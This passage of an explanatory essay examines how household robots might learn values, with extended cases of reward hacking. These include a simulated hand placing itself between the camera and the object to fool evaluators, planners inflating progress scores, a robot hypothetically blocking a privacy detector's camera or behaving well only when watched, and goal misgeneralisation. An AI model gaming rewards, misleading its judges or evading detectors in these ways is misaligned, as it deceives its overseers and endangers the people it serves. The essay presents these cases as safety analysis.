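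The objection covers three different failures. In reward hacking, the reward signal is flawed, and the robot earns high reward while defeating the signal's purpose. In the second failure, the robot's behaviour misleads or flatters whoever judges it, so the judge rewards bad conduct. In goal misgeneralisation, the robot does well throughout training but has learned a goal other than the intended one, which shows only in a new home. Correcting the reward would not fix this third failure, because the reward was already correct.

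### Questions that pay and intrusions that cost nothing

In the diary example, asking first had a value score of +1. Suppose the program awards that point for every question, and each question after the first lowers the task score by 0.5. At w = 2, asking once scores 9 in total. Each further question adds 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, so asking eleven times scores 24, and the robot never stops asking.

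Lowering the weight w does not help, because no value makes the robot ask exactly once. Asking once earns more reward than clearing the desk only when w exceeds 1.5, but extra questions increase the reward whenever w exceeds 0.5. The designer has to change what earns the point. Awarding it only once per object would stop the repeated questions, although the robot might then ask about every mug.

Penalties fail differently because the robot loses points only for intrusions that a detector registers. With a penalty alone, leaving the diary scored highest once w exceeded 2. If the detector misses half of all intrusions at random, clearing everything scores 10 − 0.5w on average, so w must exceed 4. If it catches one in ten, w must exceed 20, and each false alarm then deducts ten times as many points as it would at w = 2.

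If the detector misses intrusions at random, every intrusion still carries some expected penalty. But if it never recognises a diary with a plain cover, the robot is not penalised for taking one, however heavily intrusions are weighted. The robot might even learn to cause the misses, for example by keeping its arm between the camera and the diary. A separate limit on harm has the same flaw, since it counts only the intrusions that the detector catches. Keeping the robot uncertain about its reward gives it a reason to consult people, but only while it stays uncertain.

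### Two grasps that only counted as grasps

In Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019), the roboticist Erdem Bıyık describes programming a robot arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it in the air. He required the hand to be closed, the cylinder to be above a certain height, and the hand to be at the same height. Instead of grasping the cylinder, the arm met all three conditions by rolling it to the edge of the table, hitting it upwards and making a fist next to it in the air.

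In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that misled its human evaluators by placing itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't tell from one camera angle that the hand wasn't holding the object.

The arm and the hand tried many movements, and training kept the ones that scored well, so neither had to intend to cheat. Similarly, a parent who glances in from the doorway and praises a clear desk would reward a robot for hiding the diary in a drawer.

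### How well models judge robots

Both cases are old, and researchers now often use a vision-language model as the judge. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the recordings from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the researchers compared these scores with ones that people had checked. GPT-5 was wrong by 0.81 points on average and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. The most accurate model, RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, was still wrong by 0.67. Accuracy also varied widely between settings. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one group of recordings and 1.37 on another.

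Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from a person or from one of two models. They tested the arm in 20 trials per task for each source of rewards.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

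The results under a person's reward support the proposal, since they show that reward can teach what the designer wants when the signal is accurate. They also show how much the outcome depends on the judge, although both tasks were much easier to recognise than an invasion of privacy.

A low success rate can come from reward hacking or from a reward too vague to teach the robot much. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, separated the two by comparing a model's estimates of the robot's progress with its actual progress. Robots trained from scratch on 40 tasks, most of them in simulation. When GPT-5 or Gemini gave the rewards, training failed mainly through reward hacking, where the model's progress estimates were high while the task remained undone. Failures with SOLE-R1, the researchers' own reward model, more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.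 Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, compared with 7 with GPT-5.

Reward hacking increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on videos of experts. That version gave inflated scores to situations that merely looked close to the goal. This supports the earlier argument that reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour.

The wording of the goal can also change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models the same recordings of real robots with differently worded instructions. In one example, a model gave opposite scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The most disruptive paraphrases replaced an action with a description of its result, or the reverse. Given these paraphrases, GPT-5.1 scored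 the same recording as a failure under one wording and a success under another in 30% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 61%. The specialised RoboReward models did so in only 9% to 11%. Newer models may be steadier, but within the families tested, larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

### When good and bad behaviour increase together

Before they trust a reward model, engineers usually test whether it separates successes from failures and whether the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that a reward model can pass both tests while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

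In one experiment, a simulated arm was trained to open the middle drawer of three, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Before training, the arm opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper one instead in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the upper drawer by 10.9. When the arm trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, its success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

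Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Reward used in training | Opened the correct drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

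The update rule from the diary example explains this result. An action becomes more likely if its reward is above the average. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average across all attempts was only 0.32, because most achieved very little. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both well above that average, so both became more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

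A robot just learning to tidy the teenager's desk would be in a similar position. Most of its early attempts would leave mugs on the desk or knock them to the floor. Clearing everything, including the diary, would score far higher than those attempts, even if the judge gave a slightly higher score for clearing the rest and leaving the diary alone. As the robot's success rate rose, it would also intrude more often.

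Luo and colleagues point out that the same condition predicts when training on human feedback makes language models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. This happens when flattery earns more reward than the average response, even if it doesn't earn the highest reward.

Engineers can also use this explanation to check for problems before training. They run the untrained policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This check was correct in all nine of the researchers' studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction before training. In a cube-stacking task, the check predicted a problem in one of three arrangements.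 Training then raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated this mistake in the other two.

The check needs only 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, which is few enough for a person to label by watching videos. But someone must first decide which bad outcomes to label. If nobody thinks to include intrusion, a robot that takes the diary counts as a success.

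The last row of the table shows the results of a fix. After each simulated attempt, a program put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, made new images of the scene, and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then scored below the average attempt, at 0.19 against 0.27, and training no longer made this mistake clearly more common. The fix works for an instruction like "open the middle drawer", but not for "tidy the desk", which doesn't name the objects it covers.

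### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfect judge can only reward what happens in training. Suppose every private paper in the training homes lay open with its handwriting visible, and the judge always correctly rewarded the robot for leaving it alone. The robot might have learned to respect private papers, or only to avoid visible handwriting. Both goals would earn the same reward in training, but the second would give the robot no reason to leave a closed diary alone in a new home.

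*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this failure as one in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show that it can happen even when the designers specify the reward correctly. In one of their simulations, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which protected it but earned no points. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, so it gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem, because it had met situations without monsters.

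Shah and colleagues give another example, which resembles the robot that never stops asking. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask a person for two unknown numbers. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" No reward was involved, but all ten examples fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

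A robot could therefore ask too many questions because it is rewarded for each one, or because every room it trained in contained something to ask about. A family would find it hard to tell which was the cause, but engineers would have to fix the first by changing the reward and the second by adding training rooms with nothing private in them.

Current robot controllers make similar mistakes. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a controller told to pick up the salad dressing still made the motion of grasping it after the researchers had removed it, and behaved almost the same when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a controller that had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers changed the name, it still reached for the original fruit in all 10 attempts. When they instead swapped the fruit with another object,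 it grasped the right object in only 3 of 18 attempts.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that five models closed their grippers almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training, although a different object was now there. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), controllers mostly kept to their original target after the instruction named another object in the scene. These results show how a robot can perform well by remembering a place instead of following an instruction. Many controllers learn by imitation, and none of the tests involved a human value, so the results are not evidence against reward in particular.

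More varied training worked for the agent that collected shields, but random variety may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents in simulated grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal when training varied their surroundings at random. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which rare cases hardly affect. If one home in a hundred contains a closed diary and taking it loses 3 points, the average falls by only 0.03. The paper favours methods that look for environments with high *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. In the home with the closed diary, the regret is the full 3 points. These methods were more robust in the paper's experiments, although they did not always find the best policy. They also depend on the designer including homes with closed diaries among the possible environments.

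### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

If learning to exploit one reward made a robot behave worse in other ways, that would be more serious than the nuisance of endless questions. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learn to hack rewards can also start to misbehave in other ways. Jeung and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that training a model too hard on a flawed reward can lead to "emergent misalignment", or bad behaviour that goes beyond the original exploit.

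The study was about language models, not robots, so it is more relevant to a robot's planner, which is a language model with vision, than to a controller that produces only movements. If engineers find a planner exploiting a reward, the study gives them a reason to test it for other misconduct, but it does not show that a robot that cheats at tidying will also read private diaries.

### Whether rules and constitutions escape the problem

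A written norm has two advantages over a value term in the reward. First, it gives the robot no score to inflate. If a rule forbids moving a diary without permission, the robot gains nothing by asking for permission repeatedly. Second, the rule's meaning does not change during training.

But the robot still needs something to interpret the rule, and engineers may have trained that component with reward. DeepMind used a penalty to make its planner follow written constraints more reliably. Constitutional AI goes further by turning a model's reading of the text into a reward, which exposes it to all the failures above. The findings on paraphrases concern task instructions, but a model might also reach different verdicts when the same privacy principle is worded differently.

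A strict safety rule can fail more often when the robot considers more possible actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a controller that proposes several short movements at a time. A program called a verifier predicts the outcome of each in simulation and selects the best. The researchers deliberately made the verifier inaccurate, for example by adding random errors of around 10 centimetres to the positions of objects. They then applied a rule that discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe and selected the remaining one predicted to make the most progress.

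The rule still allowed some unsafe movements that the verifier predicted were safe. In the same recorded situations, it chose such a movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. Having more candidates made it more likely that one would appear both safe and productive only because of an error. Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the verifier's own predictions can eliminate these choices.

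More search did reduce violations on average. Across 60 simulated test cases and three kinds of verifier error, the share of attempts with a violation was 10.3% when the first candidate proposed was used. Choosing from 75 candidates by a weighted score for safety and progress reduced this to 9.1%, or to 4.5% with an accurate verifier. The errors therefore removed about four-fifths of the possible reduction.

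Rules have this problem too, but it can be less severe. A shield with an imperfect diary detector fails when the detector happens to be wrong. If the robot is also trained with that detector, or uses it to search for actions, it will tend to find the detector's errors. The safest check probably uses its own sensors and plays no part in the robot's training or choice of actions.

### A driver's test for values

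Watching a robot behave well does not reveal which reward it is following, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) propose a short test, like a driving test, that a person could give to any robot. They count a robot as aligned with a person if its policy is the best possible under that person's reward. The test uses the fewest questions that can establish this.

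Brown and colleagues begin with the set of all rewards that fit a behaviour. With the original value scores for the diary, asking first fits every weight of 1.5 or more. But at exactly 1.5, asking and clearing tie, so a robot that asks first one time might clear the desk the next. Brown and colleagues therefore use a narrower set, containing only rewards whose best policies would all satisfy the person, which here means weights above 1.5.

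Suppose the family also wants the robot to rescue the diary from spreading water, which it does only at weights below 3.5, as in the spilled vase example. Two comparisons are then enough for the whole test:

| Situation | The robot must prefer | Weights that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dry desk | Asking to clearing | Above 1.5 |
| Water spreading towards the diary | Moving it to asking | Below 3.5 |

A robot with a weight of 3 passes, while one with a weight of 4 fails the second comparison. The test is short because the family only needs to know whether the weight is in the acceptable range, not its exact value.

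In one of the paper's simulated grid worlds, two comparisons were also enough to verify any robot that met the method's assumptions. In a driving simulation, where a program stood in for the human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six questions. A pilot study with preferences from real people produced a test that was 72% accurate, which would be too low to rely on when deciding whether to let a robot into a teenager's bedroom.

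The method assumes that the robot acts rationally to maximise some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the person's reward also uses. Brown and colleagues call the second assumption their biggest, but say that robots can learn to detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants, and then ask about what is missing. That might help when the robot lacks a feature, but the test may lack one instead. A robot that had learned to respect privacy only when somebody was watching could pass both comparisons with a parent in the room, because the test has no feature for being watched.

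A neural network that controls an arm from camera images may not maximise any single reward, so its answers to a few questions might not predict what it does in other rooms. The paper shows that exact verification is impossible if the tester can only observe the robot's actions, since the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify a robot, within a chosen margin of error, across infinitely many others with the same states and the same human reward. But the tester must construct any environment required and obtain the robot's complete policy in each, which no family could do. A family could still choose situations in which a robot with the wrong goal would behave differently from one with the right goal, such as a closed diary, a room with nothing private in it, or an open letter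 when nobody seems to be watching. Passing these tests would rule out the wrong goals that someone had thought of, but not necessarily others.

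## Whose values the robot follows, and whether the household can change them

A family that wants to test its robot with closed diaries and open letters must first agree on what the robot should do with them. In the diary example, the parent wants a clear desk and the teenager wants the robot to ask her. By the time the family gets the robot, the maker has usually already set the reward that determines whose preference it follows.

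Fixing the robot's values at the factory has advantages. The maker can test one set of values thoroughly, guests know roughly what to expect, and a father who pries cannot adjust the robot to help him. But homes differ even in small courtesies, so no single factory setting is likely to suit every family. In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme describe a host who tells visitors they can take off their shoes if they want. Some visitors are glad to, while others feel uncomfortable and may or may not go along with it. Abbo and Belpaeme also ask how a robot that cleans at the most convenient time should behave when there are guests or when somebody is unwell.

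### Eight thousand household conflicts

A value conflict is a situation in which each available action serves one human value at the expense of another. The *RobotValues* benchmark from Han and colleagues contains 8,707 such situations in homes. Each has an image from the robot's viewpoint, a short description of the task and a list of possible actions. In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area to make room for shelves when it finds a woman absorbed in an open box of mementos.

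Filming thousands of real families would have invaded their privacy, so Han and colleagues generated the scenes:

1. A program picked a respondent from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, and combined details such as country, age and household size with a room and a time of day. A language model then wrote a scene in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do.
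2. A model proposed 17 actions for the scene, each favouring a different value from two lists in earlier research on robots.
3. For everyone affected, a model wrote a first-person reaction to each action and recorded whether that person would support it. A model then inferred from these reactions which value the action put first.
4. An image generator drew the scene. Software discarded faulty or implausible material at each stage, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images.

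Just over half of the 16,000 original scenes remained, with 59,612 actions in total, or nearly seven per scene. The imagined reactions matter because an action can serve different values in different circumstances. Someone who turns off a light may be saving energy or helping a baby to sleep.

Han and colleagues also sorted the values into ten broad norms for household robots, including safety, privacy, following the owner's commands and *accommodation*, which means fitting in with what people are doing.

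### What the planners chose by default

Han and colleagues first asked ten vision-language models to choose the most appropriate action in each scene. They repeated every question five times with the actions in a different order, then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each norm.

Safety and accommodation scored consistently high. Privacy and security (here, safeguarding sensitive information) scored low in several models. The method compares the chosen action with each rejected one, so a model that chose at random would score about the same on every norm. The small share of actions that put privacy first (8%) therefore does not explain its low score.

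A family that buys a robot with one of these planners therefore gets a ranking of values it did not choose. The robot's maker may not have chosen the ranking either, if it came from data someone else used to train the model.

### Telling a planner to put another value first

The obvious remedy is to tell the planner what matters. Han and colleagues named one norm in the prompt and asked the model to choose an action that put it first. In some cases the model's default choice already served that norm, and in others it served a different one.

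| Norm in the prompt | Average accuracy of the ten models | Range | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the default choice | 73.9% | 65.3% to 79.7% | About 35% |
| Conflicts with the default choice | 19.3% | 13.4% to 24.6% | About 20% |

In the conflicting cases, the models chose wrongly about 80% of the time, no better than guessing. They did move away from their default choices, so this isn't quite the same as ignoring the prompt. A model that always repeated its default would have scored zero, because that choice served a different norm.

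Han and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. A model might not recognise which value an action serves, or it might recognise the value and still not choose the action. To tell these apart, they also asked the models which norm each action most directly served. Models that answered correctly followed the prompt better, but their accuracy in conflicting cases was still only 15.9% to 29.3%. Better recognition alone would not fix most of the failures. A planner could recognise that leaving the diary alone protects privacy, be told to put privacy first, and still clear the desk.

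Accuracy improved a little when the prompt named the particular value at stake, such as protecting an item labelled for somebody with an allergy, but it still averaged only 25.2% in conflicting cases. A family might therefore do slightly better to write "leave her diary for her to put away" than "respect privacy", but could not rely on either instruction.

### Training a planner to follow the family's choice

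Han and colleagues then trained one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70% of the scenes, giving it the requested norm and the correct action to imitate for each. On scenes kept out of training, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18.0% to 77.8%. The earlier failures were therefore not inherent to small models, which is encouraging because a robot may have to run its planner on its own hardware.

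The improvement carried over only modestly to other tests. On a collection of chatbot responses that express different values, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.5%. The *RobotValues* test scenes came from the same generators and labelling process as the training scenes, so part of the larger gain there may come from learning how those models write and label.

This training used imitation rather than reward. An engineer could instead give the planner a point whenever it chose an action that served the requested norm, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. The results are good evidence against relying on a prompt alone with these models, but not evidence that reward would do better.

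Han and colleagues also trained the model to follow whichever norm the prompt named, rather than to value privacy in particular. This would let a family choose its own priorities, but the ten norms include obeying the owner's commands and maximising the owner's interests. A father could put either of those above his daughter's privacy, and a well-trained model would follow that ranking.

The benchmark also differs from a real home. Its images are synthetic, and no physical robot carried out the actions. The models only had to choose from a written list, whereas a robot in the teenager's bedroom would first have to generate the option of asking. No residents reacted to the actions either. Two of the researchers checked a sample of about 100 value labels and almost always agreed with the software, but this cannot show that a real grandmother or teenager would have reacted as the model predicted.

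Han and colleagues concentrated on models used in robotics, most of them with two to eight billion parameters, and left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They considered including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but its cost and usage limits made a full test impractical. The strongest planners of late 2026 might follow such instructions much better than the models tested.

### What people expect when norms conflict

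The ten norms come from a survey by Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, which asked people directly. They gave 301 Americans and 435 Chinese participants 15 situations in which a household robot could not satisfy every norm. Participants rated each possible response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The paper reports six of the situations, including these:

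| Situation | Robot's response | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire or burst pipe while you are in the bathroom | Barge in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| A guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| You ask for an opinion on an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
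| Details are missing from a grocery order | Ask you | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past orders | 3.72 | 4.47 |

The outfit figures also cover versions in which a friend or a stranger asked. On average, American participants wanted the robot to burst into the bathroom, while Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock. The two groups differed most over a robot that said nothing about an allergy. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asian countries and that people there take them less seriously. Both groups gave their highest rating to a third response, in which the robot quietly told only the owner.

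People's answers also depended on the circumstances. They were more willing to let the robot enter without permission for a fire than for a burst pipe. This is awkward for methods that require a complete ranking of values, since the same person may put safety above privacy in one emergency and below it in another. Chinese participants wanted the robot to be more tactful towards its owner or a friend than towards a stranger, while the relationship made no significant difference to American participants' answers.

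People within each country also disagreed, so selling robots with American and Chinese settings might not suit everyone. The average American and Chinese ratings for barging into the bathroom were 0.8 points apart. But the American ratings were so spread out that, if they followed a bell curve, two Americans picked at random would typically differ by about 2 points, and those two people could easily share a household.

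The comparison between countries is imperfect because the Chinese participants were about ten years younger on average and more of them were women. Everyone was also rating an imaginary robot, and people might feel differently about knocking after a year with a real one.

Li and colleagues addressed participants as the robot's owners, which is a more important limitation for a shared home. Participants preferred that a robot that had witnessed an accident give evidence to an investigator only on the owner's instructions (5.40) rather than always tell the truth (4.71). Americans supported honesty more when the owner was not to blame. The injured person or the guest with the allergy might have answered differently, but the survey didn't ask anyone to answer from their position.

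### An administrator for the robot

In 2023, Abbo and Belpaeme ran focus groups in which 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, produced 12 designs for a robot that understood human values. The researchers asked whom each robot should obey if people gave it conflicting orders.

For nine of the 12 designs, participants wanted an administrator or owner to be in charge of the robot and responsible for it. Four designs let other people get permission for particular actions. Two relied on the robot to work out from the family hierarchy whom to obey. That would save the family some effort, but the robot might conclude that the person who gives the most orders should have the most authority.

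Participants also disagreed about how the robot should handle a conflict. In two designs it would freeze, and in one it would choose the less harmful action. One participant suggested that the robot ask people for their reasons. If one person told it to clear the table and another told it not to, it would ask why, learn that the second person wanted another glass of water, and then decide. This seems the most sensible suggestion for small disagreements, but a teenager may not want to explain why her diary is private, and she shouldn't have to.

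Most of the designs contained rules that nobody could break, such as a ban on harming people. Two designs let users teach the robot values by speaking to it. For private rooms, participants expected the robot to learn from the household's habits or be told where not to go, and some wanted it to knock. Participants also repeatedly asked that the robot process data locally and send none of it to outside services.

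These were short sessions with a few young people, and several participants revised their designs once they started to think about the risks. Abbo and Belpaeme concluded that people were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values. The findings are useful as a list of possible arrangements, but they are weak evidence of how many families would want each one.

### Feedback, weights, rules and sentences

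Whoever is in charge needs some way to change the robot. The approaches differ in what a family can alter and how soon that affects behaviour:

| Approach | What the family changes | When behaviour changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Adds comparisons or corrections | Usually after retraining | A few choices count for little against the maker's data |
| Value term | Changes the weight | After retraining, unless the policy accepts different weights | The effects are hard to foresee |
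| Explicit rule | Adds or removes a norm | At the next action | Somebody has to formalise the norm |
| Prompt | Adds a sentence | At the next request | The planner may not follow it |

Giving feedback requires the least technical knowledge from a family, but it may take a lot of time. Suppose the maker trained the reward model on 1,000 comparisons, and in 900 of them people preferred a completely clear desk to one with the diary still on it. The odds are 9 to 1, which gives a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of clearing. If the family adds 50 comparisons that all favour leaving the diary, the odds fall to 900 to 150, or 6 to 1, and the gap is still about 1.8. The family would need 800 such comparisons to reach a tie. At the pace of the participants with paralysis in the meal-preparation study, that would take almost ten hours.

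The maker could give the family's choices more weight. If each choice counted for more than 16 of the original comparisons, 50 choices would be enough. But careless answers would get the same extra weight. To change the robot's behaviour, someone would also have to retrain the policy on the new reward, then check that the robot had not become worse at handling dishes.

A privacy slider that changed the weight w would look simpler, but the maker would have to train one policy to work at many weights, because the slider would have no effect on a policy trained at a single weight. The slider could still mislead people. In the diary example, weights of 3 and 4 lead to different behaviour only when water threatens the diary, so the family wouldn't discover the difference until after a spill. A limit on harm is easier to explain than a weight, but changing it also requires retraining.

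A new rule in a shield takes effect immediately, without changing the network. The main difficulty is that writing the rule precisely and checking it against the others takes expertise. A maker could make this easier by offering a menu of tested rules, such as "never move this person's papers without asking", so that the family would only have to choose the person. Rules that aren't on the menu would still be difficult to add.

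Anyone can write a new sentence in the prompt, but the conflicting cases in *RobotValues* suggest that it may fail when the planner would otherwise do something else, which is when the family most needs it to work. Abbo and Belpaeme are considering both approaches for their own robots. They would begin with written descriptions of values inside a language model, which can interpret everyday situations, but they also see a case for a formal model because its reasoning is easier to inspect. They plan to test their system with people from varied backgrounds but have not yet reported results.

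### Parent, child, guest and manufacturer

A robot that is easy to change raises the question of who may change it. One tempting answer is to average everybody's values. Suppose the parent gives privacy a weight of 0 and the teenager gives it a weight of 3. With the original scores, they would value the three options like this:

| Option | Parent | Teenager | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
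| Clear everything | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Leave the diary | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ask first | 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |

Averaging gives a tie between clearing everything and asking first. If the robot instead chose the option that was best for the less satisfied person, it would leave the diary alone, which was neither person's first choice. Both methods are reasonable, so someone has to make a moral decision about which to use.

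Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the teenager claimed a weight of 4, the averages would be 8 for clearing, 8 for leaving and 9 for asking, so she would get her way. Her father would then have a reason to overstate his wish for a clear desk. Both methods also assume that a point means as much to him as to her, which is hard to check.

Families usually divide decisions among their members. A parent decides when the kitchen gets cleaned, for example, while a teenager decides who reads her diary. A robot could follow a similar division, with the administrator setting its rules for shared rooms and chores and each person setting its rules for their own belongings. Each person could make the robot more careful with their things, and no one else could relax that protection.

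This arrangement protects the teenager better than a single administrator would, particularly if she needs protection from that administrator. But the robot would have to recognise who was speaking and whose notebook was on the desk. Parents also have legitimate reasons to overrule a small child who has hidden pills in a drawer, and families would disagree about the age when that authority should end.

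Guests are in the weakest position because they do not set up the robot, may not know what it records, and are unlikely to read its house rules. To protect their privacy, the manufacturer would in practice have to build in settings that the administrator cannot switch off. This is the best argument for keeping some values out of the household's control. The unbreakable rules in the focus groups' designs could serve the same purpose if they covered privacy as well as physical harm.

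But the manufacturer has its own interests. It may want recordings from the home to improve its models, as 1X does. It also controls the updates, and a new planner could have different default preferences from the old one, so a sentence that worked in March might fail in April even though nobody in the house had changed it. A family would need to know when the manufacturer had changed something that affected the robot's choices, and be able to repeat its own tests afterwards.

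### European law on changes after sale

European law treats such changes mainly as a matter of safety. A new Machinery Regulation will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), and would apply to a household robot that counts as machinery. A second law, published on 24 July 2026, changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machines and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). This law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP cautions that the practical effect for machines will depend on what the Commission writes. For high-risk systems that remain directly under the AI Act,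 a model already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and must then comply in full. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety function to preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property, and excludes AI intended only for convenience or automation. An update that made a robot less careful with diaries would therefore probably not trigger the high-risk duties by itself, although data protection law could still apply to what the robot recorded.
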